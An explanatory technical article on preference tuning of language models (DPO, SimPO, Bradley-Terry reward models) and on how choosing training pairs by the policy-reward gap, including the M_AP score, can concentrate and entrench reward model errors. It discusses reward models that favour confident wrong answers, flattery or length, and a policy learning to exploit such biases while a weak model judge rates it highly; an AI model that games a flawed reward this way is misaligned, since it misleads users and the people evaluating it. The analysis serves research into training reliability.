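# How model-driven selection of preference data can entrench reward model errors

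## What are reward models, preference pairs and implicit rewards?

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it further to answer questions, a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits post-training into three methods: instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns from comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

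Preference tuning handles matters that have no answer key, such as tone or how much detail a reader wants. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly gather a limited number and use them to train a reward model, which then judges responses in place of people. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually make it by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model. Lambert describes reward models as proxies for the true objective, so their scores can be wrong.

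### One pair, from prompt to training step

In an invented example, a prompt asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The policy (the language model being trained) picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. One response reads "I think it was 1932, but you may want to check." The other reads "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930." The reward model scores the first 0.5 and the second 2.0, so the pipeline marks the second as preferred and the first as rejected. The difference between the scores, 1.5, is the pair's explicit margin. A training step then makes the policy more likely to produce the second answer and less likely to produce the first.

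The bridge opened in 1932, so the reward model has ranked this pair the wrong way round. Nothing in the procedure would reveal the error, because every step after scoring works the same way whether or not the label is right.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for example, built preference pairs without human annotators. It took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and sampled five responses to each. It then scored the responses with PairRM, an off-the-shelf reward model, and kept the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

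### What the scores mean

A score of 2.0 means nothing until a formula links it to choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with rewards r, it gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half. The bridge pair's margin of 1.5 gives about 0.82, so the reward model in effect predicts that the flat, wrong answer would win about 82 comparisons in 100.

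The same formula trains the reward model in the first place. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the one the annotator rejected. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. If the reward model puts a margin of 1.5 on a pair and the annotator agreed with its order, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose the other response, it is 1.70.

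These formulas depend only on the margin, the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten to every score for one prompt wouldn't change any predicted choice, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. A score of 2.0 is neither good nor bad by itself, and it can mean different things on different prompts.

### The reward inside the policy

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards high scores while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The objective to maximise is

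average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that this objective has a known best solution:

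π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

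and now Z(x) is harmless. It depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Subtract the equation for the rejected response from the equation for the preferred one, and it cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log[ π*(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π*(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

The left side is the explicit margin. The right side contains only probabilities that the two language models assign to the responses. For any policy π, the implicit reward of a response is β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], and the implicit margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The explicit and implicit margins are equal at the optimum.

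DPO then trains the policy with the reward model's own loss, putting implicit rewards where the scores used to be:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

In the bridge example with β set to 0.1, the policy and the reference model are identical before training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If some steps later the log-probability of the flat answer has risen by 4 and that of the hedged answer has fallen by 6, the implicit margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. The explicit margin was 1.5, which leaves a policy-reward gap (explicit margin minus implicit margin) of 0.5. Small values of β permit very large movements away from the reference model. To close the gap here, training would have to raise the odds of the flat answer over the hedged one to e^15, or about 3.3 million, times what they were in the reference model.

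DPO also weights each pair's update in proportion to σ(−implicit margin), as Rafailov and colleagues show. For the bridge pair, that weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.27 once the margin reaches 1.0. A pair that the policy orders against its label gets more than 0.5. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs on which policy and label disagree, even when nobody has selected the data.

The equality of margins describes the exact optimum of the regularized objective, and a real training run may end up elsewhere. DPO trains on labels, without the scores. If the labels were sampled with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the bridge pair would come out reversed 18% of the time, and the loss would be lowest at a margin of exactly 1.5. Most pipelines instead always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the loss on that pair keeps shrinking as the implicit margin grows past 1.5. Huang, Wu and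 colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, call this a unidirectional update. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses the degenerate solutions that DPO can reach on sampled preference data, and proposes training the implicit reward to match the explicit one directly. The equality is best used to measure how close a policy has come to its reward model.

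Meng and colleagues define the implicit reward differently. In their method, SimPO, it is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

(β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The formula needs no reference model, which saves memory and computation, and the division by length offsets the tendency of longer responses to have lower total log-probability. The SimPO loss also subtracts a fixed target γ from the implicit margin, so that the preferred response has to win by a set amount. One practical attraction is that SimPO's implicit reward already differs between responses before training begins, when DPO's is zero everywhere. Huang and colleagues adopted it for that reason.

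But the two definitions are not interchangeable. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. The derivation above relies on the reference model and doesn't divide by length, so it doesn't guarantee that SimPO's implicit margin will ever equal the explicit one.

### Choosing, labelling and judging

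Preference training involves choosing which pairs to train on, labeling them, and judging whether the trained policy has improved. One model can do two or all three of these tasks.

In classical active learning, the model chooses which examples to label, but the labels come from a separate source. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the standard cycle. A model starts from a few labelled examples, picks more from a large unlabelled pool, and sends them to an "oracle", typically a human annotator. It then trains on the answers and picks again. This method exists because labelling takes so much work. Marking up speech sound by sound, for instance, can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts. The annotator can contradict the model, and each label adds information that the model did not have.

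In current alignment work, a model often does the labelling too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice in several open models, including Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, whose developers trained them on responses that a judge model had scored or ranked. The developers of Olmo 3 used no judge. They paired a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better. The paper's own system stays close to the classical cycle. A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty picks two responses from a pool written by 30 language models, a separate large language model labels the better one, and the reward model trains on that label.

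Models have also been given the third job, evaluating the trained policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the policy's own probabilities to choose pairs and a judge model to label them. They then measured success by how often a judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of its starting point. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 models, that family did both the labelling and the judging. Their runs with a deliberately weak judge show how this set-up can mislead. That judge often preferred the trained policy's responses in more than 90% of comparisons, while the policy's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

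| Work | Chooses the pairs or examples | Labels them | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles (classical cycle) | the model in training | typically a person | accuracy on labelled data |
| Meng and colleagues | PairRM, as best and worst of five | PairRM | GPT-4 models, on chat benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | a metric built from reward model and policy | the reward model | chat benchmarks |
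| Melikidze and colleagues | a reward model | a separate language model | standard benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | the policy | a judge model | a judge model, plus standard benchmarks |

When a reward model labels the preference pairs, labels cost almost nothing, so developers select pairs to get a better policy from fewer training pairs rather than to save annotators' time. Using the reward model as the labeler also removes the outside correction that human labels can provide. If a reward model's scores help choose a pair and the same scores then label it, no step in between can show that the scores were wrong.

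### Two kinds of error

How much that matters depends on the kind of mistakes a reward model makes. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a common formal model in which each piece of feedback depends on a person, an example and a random noise term. They also warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, in which case it is wrong to model them as noise.

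A reward model's errors are random if they follow no pattern across pairs, even though the model normally gives the same input the same score. Suppose a reward model compares two translations of a sentence and scores the slightly worse one 1.2 and the better one 1.1 because of a quirk in how it processes an unusual surname. On other pairs, similar quirks favour the better response. Over thousands of pairs, these errors largely cancel and don't pull the policy in any consistent direction.

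In the bridge pair, the reward model favoured the wrong answer because it sounded confident. This error is systematic, because the model would make the same error on any prompt where a confident wrong answer is paired with a hedged right one. Adding more pairs like this does not cancel the error, and the policy learns to sound confident.

Errors of this second kind are well documented. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, several of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. Some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", and others were direct. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one trait at a time,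 such as length, jargon or vagueness, and had people and preference models judge the same pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The exaggerated traits had a mild negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

Length is a messier case. In tests by Fein and colleagues, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, as reward models are commonly assumed to do, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for wordiness when curating the training data. Favouring length isn't always a mistake, since longer answers sometimes contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the link between length and reward as legitimate for that reason. Whether a given preference counts as an error therefore depends on what people would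 have chosen, and a pipeline in which models do all three jobs doesn't collect human choices.

Some developers now select the pairs with the largest policy-reward gaps because they expect the policy to learn most from them. The central question is whether this rule concentrates training on pairs that the reward model gets wrong and, if so, whether repeated training builds those errors into the policy until a check that relies on the same reward model can no longer detect them.

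## How are pairs chosen by the gap between policy and reward model?

Huang and colleagues built the gap rule from two older ones. One uses only the reward model and favours pairs with a large explicit margin. The other uses only the policy and favours pairs with a small implicit margin. Some evidence supported each rule, but one can favour a pair that the other rejects.

### Two older rules

The argument for large explicit margins is that some comparisons matter more than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, illustrate this with a question about how to accessorize a strapless dress. Two of the answers give similar advice, and a third just offers links. Ordinary DPO ignores that the third answer loses by much more than the second. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply each pair's DPO loss by its explicit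 margin raised to a power α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a pair with a margin of 4 counts twice as much as one with a margin of 1.

This method reweights pairs rather than selecting them, since every pair stays in the training set. It assumes that the reward model's scores can distinguish essential differences from minor ones. On one of the two datasets, which consists of summaries that people had compared, the reward model's preference matched the human label about 71% of the time. In the DPO runs, though, the labels came from people, so a bad score could give a pair too much weight but couldn't reverse its label.

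Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, used the explicit margin to choose prompts. Their system, eva, samples several responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. In the DPO version, eva measures how informative a prompt is by the difference between its best and worst scores. It samples prompts in proportion to that difference, has a language model rewrite them into new prompts, and trains on responses to the new prompts. The reward model also supplies the labels, and Ye and colleagues assume in their analysis that its scores are correct.

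The small-margin rule started from a different problem, how to spend less on annotation. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) therefore chose pairs before they were labelled. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a policy based on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, which gave 28 possible pairs, and used the policy's own probabilities to calculate the size of each pair's implicit margin. PairRM then labelled the chosen pairs in place of a human annotator. Labelling the pairs with the smallest margins led to a better policy than labelling random pairs, while labelling those with the largest margins led to a worse one.

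A small implicit margin means that the policy barely separates the two responses. Yang and colleagues report that the policy's own ranking matched the label on 54 to 55% of the small-margin pairs, close to chance, and on 61 to 63% of the large-margin pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) later used the same margin to measure how hard a pair is.

But there is also a case for choosing pairs with large implicit margins. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first picked the prompts on which the policy's output was most uncertain, then preferred pairs with a large implicit margin. They reasoned that a label corrects the policy most when the policy has ranked the pair confidently and wrongly. That only works if the label is reliable. They used GPT-4 as the annotator after finding that it repeated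 its own verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Oh and colleagues later tested a rule modelled on this one against random selection.

### Where the two rules collide

Huang and colleagues show the conflict with two pairs from the data that Meng and colleagues had released for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. (They rescaled the explicit rewards in these examples to make them comparable with the implicit ones.)

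In the first example, the prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The preferred response answers 0 and explains that Tabasco is a brand name. The rejected response is just "1". The explicit margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3. This is an excellent training pair by the reward model's standard but a poor one by the policy's, because the policy already separates the two answers clearly.

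In the second example, a user proposes a game of continuing each other's sentences. Both responses accept and ask for the first sentence in almost the same words. The explicit margin is 0.7 and the size of the implicit margin is 0.8, so the advice is reversed.

Huang and colleagues argue that neither pair is worth training on, since each pair's two margins are already about equal. That is fair for the Tabasco pair, but in the sentence game the policy's implicit rewards are −3.7 for the preferred response and −2.9 for the rejected one. With its sign included, the implicit margin is −0.8, so the policy ranks the pair the opposite way from the reward model. Omitting the sign makes little difference when the responses are this similar, but it matters a great deal for other pairs.

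### From the true gap to M_AP

Since implicit and explicit margins are equal at the optimum, the distance between them measures how much a policy still has to learn from a pair. Huang and colleagues begin with an ideal version:

M_1 = | true margin − implicit margin |

The true margin is the difference between the rewards that would reproduce people's choices. M_1 is zero when the policy separates two responses exactly as strongly as people do. It grows if the policy separates them too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction.

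Nobody can compute M_1, because nobody has the true rewards, so Huang and colleagues change it. They first drop the absolute value. DPO and SimPO keep pushing a pair's implicit margin upwards even after it has passed the target, so a pair that has overshot shouldn't rank highly. With the reward model's scores in place of the true rewards, this gives

M_+ = explicit margin − implicit margin

which is the policy-reward gap. The highest scores go to pairs on which the reward model strongly favours one response and the policy strongly favours the other. Such a conflict may mean that the policy has something to learn. It may also mean that the reward model is wrong, and Huang and colleagues found a clear example.

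The prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called, supplies a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, and requests "No answer" if the plot doesn't say. It doesn't. One response points this out and ends with "No answer". The other is a single word, "Impis" (an impi is a Zulu armed force). The reward model gives "Impis" 11.2 and the correct response 5.0, so the explicit margin is 6.2 and the label is wrong. The policy's implicit rewards are −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the correct response, an implicit margin of −5.5. Then

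M_+ = 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7

which is nearly seven times the average for the dataset. A rule that picks the largest gaps would choose this pair early, and training would push the policy away from an answer it had ranked correctly.

To avoid such pairs, Huang and colleagues put absolute values back in, this time around each margin separately. They call the result alignment potential:

M_AP = | explicit margin | − | implicit margin |

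For the Zulu pair this is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

The first pair of absolute value bars has no effect here, because the preferred response is the one the reward model scored higher and so the explicit margin can't be negative. The second pair makes M_AP differ from M_+ only when the policy disagrees with the label. M_AP is then lower by twice the size of the implicit margin, which for the Zulu pair is 11.

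The two scores differ by about 0.4 on average. Since the difference is never negative, at most about one pair in twenty can have a difference as large as the Zulu pair's, and ranking by M_+ puts those pairs first.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | M_+ | M_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sentence game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
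| Zulu soldiers, with an undecided policy (invented) | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

To test whether the change reduces labelling errors in general, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs by each score and had GPT-4 choose the better response to the prompt in a sample of 1,000 of them. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model more often on pairs selected by M_AP than on those selected by M_+. This was true both in the data made with Gemma, where Huang and colleagues call the difference notable, and in the data made with Llama.

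This is decent evidence that M_AP selects mislabeled pairs less often than M_+ does. But the check has no random sample of pairs for comparison, so M_AP could still select mislabeled pairs more often than random selection would.

### What M_AP lets through

The last row of the table keeps the Zulu pair's wrong label and changes only the policy, which now has no preference between the two responses. M_AP rises from 0.7 to 6.2, nearly five times the average, so the mislabeled pair moves to the top of the ranking.

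M_AP can lower the rank of a wrong label only when the policy strongly prefers one of the responses, and it doesn't matter whether that response is the better one. Suppose the reward model had been right about the Zulu pair by 6.2 and the policy wrong by 5.5. M_AP would again be 0.7, and the rule would pass over a pair that could have corrected the policy's confident mistake. Muldrew and colleagues wanted exactly these pairs, and could safely select them because they trusted their annotator.

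The pairs that remain at the top are those where the reward model's margin between the responses is large and the policy's is close to zero. If the policy is as close to guessing on these pairs as Yang and colleagues found on their small-margin pairs, it provides almost no check on the label. The selection then relies most on the reward model where the policy can't help catch its errors. Neither margin shows how often the reward model is wrong on such pairs, so that has to be measured separately.

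### What counts as the policy's judgment

DPO's implicit reward is zero before training, so using it would make M_AP equal to the explicit margin. Huang and colleagues therefore used SimPO's average log-probability per token.

Before preference training, the implicit reward reflects how predictable text is to the policy, which may be related to quality but also depends on other things. In the Tabasco and Zulu examples, the two short responses, "1" and "Impis", have implicit rewards of −7.7 and −8.9, while the two longer ones have −1.4 and −3.4. Later words in a sentence are usually easier to predict than the first, so a full sentence will often have a better average whatever it says. The right answer about Zulu soldiers may have scored higher because of its form. Huang and colleagues read the example as a sign that language models can discern preferences, and cite other work to that effect.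 Two pairs can't settle this, but they show that the margin that M_AP relies on to catch errors can be large for reasons unrelated to which answer is correct.

The two margins also have no common unit. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore divided each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiplied the implicit one by a tuning parameter α:

M_AP = | explicit margin | / σ_r − α · | implicit margin | / σ_π

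They tried values of α from 0.25 to 5 and used values from 0.5 to 5, depending on the experiment. They list the need to tune α as a limitation of the method. Tuning also weakens the original interpretation, because the difference between two rescaled margins, one of them multiplied by a tuned constant, is no longer the distance to any optimum. The score is better described as a blend of the older rules. A very small α ranks pairs by large explicit margin, and a very large α ranks them by small implicit margin. No value of α helps with the undecided policy in the table, because its implicit margin is zero and stays zero when multiplied by α.

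### Results

For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues used the datasets that Meng and colleagues had built from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B responses, scored by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM. As before, each pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses, so it has the largest explicit margin available for its prompt. The selection rules therefore choose among pairs already selected once by reward.

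Huang and colleagues ranked the pairs by each score, kept the top 40% (about 24,000 pairs), and trained the corresponding model on them for one epoch with the SimPO loss. A baseline used a random 40% of the pairs. They evaluated the trained models on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts and compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4.

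M_AP scored highest on every benchmark for both models. It beat random selection by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. The two older rules also beat random selection, but by less. M_AP kept its lead when PairRM supplied the labels and when DPO replaced SimPO as the training method.

Those are large gains for a change that takes almost no extra work, but all the judges were language models. Meng and colleagues list the same November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues also used it for their agreement check. So the evidence that M_AP selects cleaner labels and the evidence that it trains better policies both depend on the same model's judgments. If GPT-4 Turbo shares one of ArmoRM's biases, neither test would reveal it.

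In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues used the self-play method of Ye and colleagues, in which the model writes some of its own prompts. They started with pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had the model rewrite those prompts, generated and scored new responses, and selected the best 10,000 new pairs, either by explicit margin or by M_AP. In another run, they added 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts without selection. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent.

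| Training data | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 pairs | 23.6 | 24.2 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| plus 10,000 ordinary pairs | 35.0 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| plus 10,000 rewritten, by explicit margin | 31.4 | 32.6 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| plus 10,000 rewritten, by M_AP | 35.4 | 34.6 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

The benefit depends heavily on the training method. With SimPO, training on pairs chosen by M_AP scores 6.1 and 7.4 points higher than training on ordinary pairs. With DPO the difference is only 0.4 and 0.2 points, or one or two answers on a benchmark of 500 prompts. Even the SimPO gains are hard to attribute to selection alone, because rewriting the prompts may itself have helped, and none of these runs used rewritten prompts picked at random. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, since they differ only in the selection score. There M_AP is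 ahead by 4.0, 2.0 and 0.6 points and behind by 0.1.

The order of the steps also matters. Ye and colleagues selected prompts first and then rewrote them. When Huang and colleagues used that order, the ordinary pairs beat the M_AP pairs on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in three of the four settings, though the M_AP pairs still led on Arena-Hard in all four.

In a larger run, a Gemma model trained on 30,000 selected pairs beat one trained on the full set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. In a longer run, Llama models trained on M_AP-selected data kept improving over three rounds and stayed ahead of those trained on ordinary data. In each round, the latest policy generated new responses and the same reward model labelled them. For this longer run, Huang and colleagues tuned a training parameter and reported the setting with the best Arena-Hard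 score, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to train on large gaps. They prove that choosing the pair with the largest M_1 at each step takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random.

The proof uses a much simplified policy that covers one prompt with n possible responses, where n is more than two, and has a separate adjustable value for each response. A response's error is its value multiplied by β, minus its reward. Only differences between responses matter, so the policy is optimal when all the errors are equal. The variance V of the errors measures how far the policy is from optimal.

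A training step on two responses, with the ideal step size, moves both errors to their midpoint. Errors of 3 and −1 both become 1. In general such a step lowers V by

(difference between the two errors)² / 2n

For a pair drawn at random, the squared difference is 2V on average, so V shrinks by a fraction 1/n per step. M_1 is the absolute difference between a pair's errors, so the pair with the largest M_1 contains the responses with the highest and lowest errors. Its squared difference is at least 4V, so V shrinks by at least 2/n. With ten responses, V shrinks by 10% per step for random pairs and at least 20% for the pair with the largest gap. Reducing the policy's distance from the optimum to 1% of its starting value takes about 87 steps at 10% and about 41 at 20%. In simulations with ten responses, Huang and colleagues found a larger advantage, with random selection needing roughly six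 times as many steps.

The proof's setting differs from the experiments in three ways. The proof assumes a new pair is picked after every step, whereas the main experiment ranked its pairs once, before training. In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. Finally, the proof weights labels by their Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the real pipeline doesn't.

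The assumption about the reward matters more. In the proof, a single reward function generates the labels, defines the optimum and sets the gaps. By the theorem, gap selection brings the policy to that optimum sooner, whether or not the reward function matches what people want. If ArmoRM's scores replace the true rewards, the proof still holds, but the policy converges on ArmoRM's preferences, including the mistaken ones, in under half the steps.

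The theorem covers M_1 but not M_AP. Computed with the reward model's scores, M_1 for the Zulu pair is 11.7, the same as M_+. Selection by M_1, which has the proven speed-up, would therefore pick that pair early, although Huang and colleagues designed M_AP to avoid this.

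## Why can a large gap point to the reward model's mistakes?

A large gap means that the reward model and the policy disagree strongly about a pair. Early in training, the policy is more likely to be wrong, because it has learned little about what people prefer. As the policy improves, its errors cause fewer of the disagreements, while the reward model's errors do not change. A simplified statistical model, which uses invented numbers and is not taken from the literature, illustrates how far this can shift the balance.

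### Two readings of one truth

Take two responses to the same prompt, A and B. Let T be the true margin, meaning how much better A is than B by people's standards (negative if B is better). The reward model and the policy each give an imperfect reading of it:

R = T + E

P = cT + U

R is the explicit margin and E is the reward model's error. P is the implicit margin and U is the policy's error. Both errors average zero and are independent of the true margin T and of each other. The number c measures how much of T the policy's probabilities already reflect. At c = 0, they contain no information about which response is better. At c = 1, the implicit margin, like the explicit margin, equals T plus an error.

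The gap is the difference between the two readings:

G = R − P = (1 − c)T + E − U

At c = 0, the gap contains the whole true margin. As c approaches 1, the true margin cancels out, leaving only the two errors.

In the bridge pair from the first section, for example, the reward model gave the flat, wrong answer a margin of 1.5 over the hedged one. Suppose people would narrowly prefer the hedged answer, so that T is −0.5 and the reward model's error is 2. Suppose also that a second pair has a true margin of 3 and an error of only 0.5, so its explicit margin is 3.5 and its label is right. For simplicity, suppose the policy makes no errors on either pair.

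At c = 0, both implicit margins are zero, and the gaps are 3.5 for the good pair and 1.5 for the bridge pair. At c = 1, the implicit margins are 3 and −0.5, and the gaps are 0.5 and 2.0. The bridge pair's gap becomes the larger one at a c of about 0.57. The responses and the reward model's scores don't change, so the mislabelled bridge pair ranks first only because of the policy's progress.

### What a large gap consists of

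Across a whole pool, the question is how much reward model error to expect behind a gap of a given size g. The error E enters the gap once, with a weight of 1, and has no connection to the other terms. Its covariance with the gap is therefore just var(E). The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, which gives

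expected E, given a gap of g = g · var(E) / var(G)

where var(G) = (1 − c)² var(T) + var(E) + var(U)

If T, E and U follow normal distributions, this is the exact average and not just the best straight line.

Suppose T has a standard deviation of 2, and E and U each have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the gap is then 4(1 − c)² + 2, which is 6 at c = 0, 3 at c = 0.5 and 2 at c = 1. The table shows how much each part contributes, on average, to a gap two standard deviations above zero.

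| c | Size of the gap | From the true margin | From the reward model's error | From the policy's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 3.27 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reward model's error makes up a sixth of a large gap at the start, a third halfway and a half at the end.

### How often the label is wrong

An inflated margin does no great harm if the better response still comes out ahead. The label is wrong only when R and T have opposite signs. For a random pair, this happens with probability

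arctan( 1/2 ) / π ≈ 0.148

where 1/2 is the standard deviation of E divided by that of T. (Plot T/2 against E and the pairs form a round cloud. The mislabelled ones fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1/2), out of a full circle of 2π.) So about 15% of the pool has the wrong label.

The labeling rule also matters for a pair with a large gap. The pipeline always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, so it labels A as preferred only if R is positive.

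At c = 0.5, a gap of 3.46 implies a true margin with a mean of 2.31 and a variance of 4 − 2²/3 = 2.67, so its standard deviation is 1.63. Zero is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so A is actually the worse response in 7.9% of cases. In 0.7% of cases, A is worse and R is also negative, so the reward model correctly labels B as preferred. The gap then becomes −3.46, and the pair drops to the bottom of the ranking. The remaining 7.2% of cases have the wrong label. Since R is positive in 99.3% of cases, about 7% of the pairs with positive R are mislabeled.

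At c = 0, the same calculation gives an average true margin of 3.27 with a standard deviation of 1.15. Zero is 2.83 standard deviations below that average, so the true margin is negative in 0.2% of cases.

At c = 1 the size of the gap is unrelated to the truth, so A is the worse response half the time. R is positive in 75% of cases, and A is worse in a third of those (25% of the total). This 33% error rate is more than double the rate in the pool.

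The next table extends the calculation to other gap sizes and to a looser rule that keeps the top 40% of the pool, the share that Huang and colleagues kept. It shows the percentage of labels that are wrong, compared with 15% for random pairs.

| c | Gap of 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations | Whole top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.2 | under 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
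| 1 | 23 | 33 | 41 | 24 |

So the same rule filters out reward model errors while the policy has learned little and collects them once the policy is competent. For gaps of two standard deviations, the rule goes from better than random to worse at a c of about 0.68.

The effect of a stricter cut-off also reverses. Keeping only the most extreme gaps reduces label errors at c = 0.5 but increases them at c = 1. A developer who tuned the cut-off on an early version of the policy could therefore be making the labels worse by using it with a later one.

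This can happen even when the policy is a worse judge than the reward model. If the policy's errors at c = 1 are twice as large as the reward model's, most of a large gap comes from the policy, but the rate of wrong labels only falls from 33% to 26%, still well above the 15% for random pairs.

All these figures are for the plain gap, M_+, and don't apply directly to M_AP, which ranks a pair lower when the policy strongly contradicts its label.

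### Regression to the mean

Random errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs, but only if they didn't influence which pairs were selected. Psychologists have encountered the problem of errors affecting selection in studies of unconscious learning. Researchers commonly give people one test of performance and another of awareness, then analyze only those who scored at or below chance on awareness. If these people still score above chance on performance, the researchers conclude that they learned without being aware of it.

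As Shanks explains in *Regressive research* (2016), the method wrongly assumes that measurement errors cancel within the selected group as they do in the whole sample. Some people got into the group through bad luck on the awareness test, so the errors don't cancel. In a simulation of 200 participants whose two scores correlated at 0.28, those with awareness scores of zero or less averaged 64 on performance, compared with about 101 for everyone. Regression to the mean is enough to produce such a result, because people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other that is imperfectly correlated with it.

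Shanks gives the expected score on the second measure as r times the score on the first, where r is their correlation and both scores are distances from the mean in standard deviations. A weaker correlation therefore means stronger regression to the mean. The correlation between the gap (G) and the reward model's error (E) is the standard deviation of E divided by that of G, which is 0.41 at c = 0, 0.58 at c = 0.5 and 0.71 at c = 1. Multiplying by two gives the errors of 0.82, 1.15 and 1.41 in the first table. The true margin's correlation with the gap is 0.82, 0.58 and 0 at the same values of c, so at c = 1 the true margin regresses all the way to the mean.

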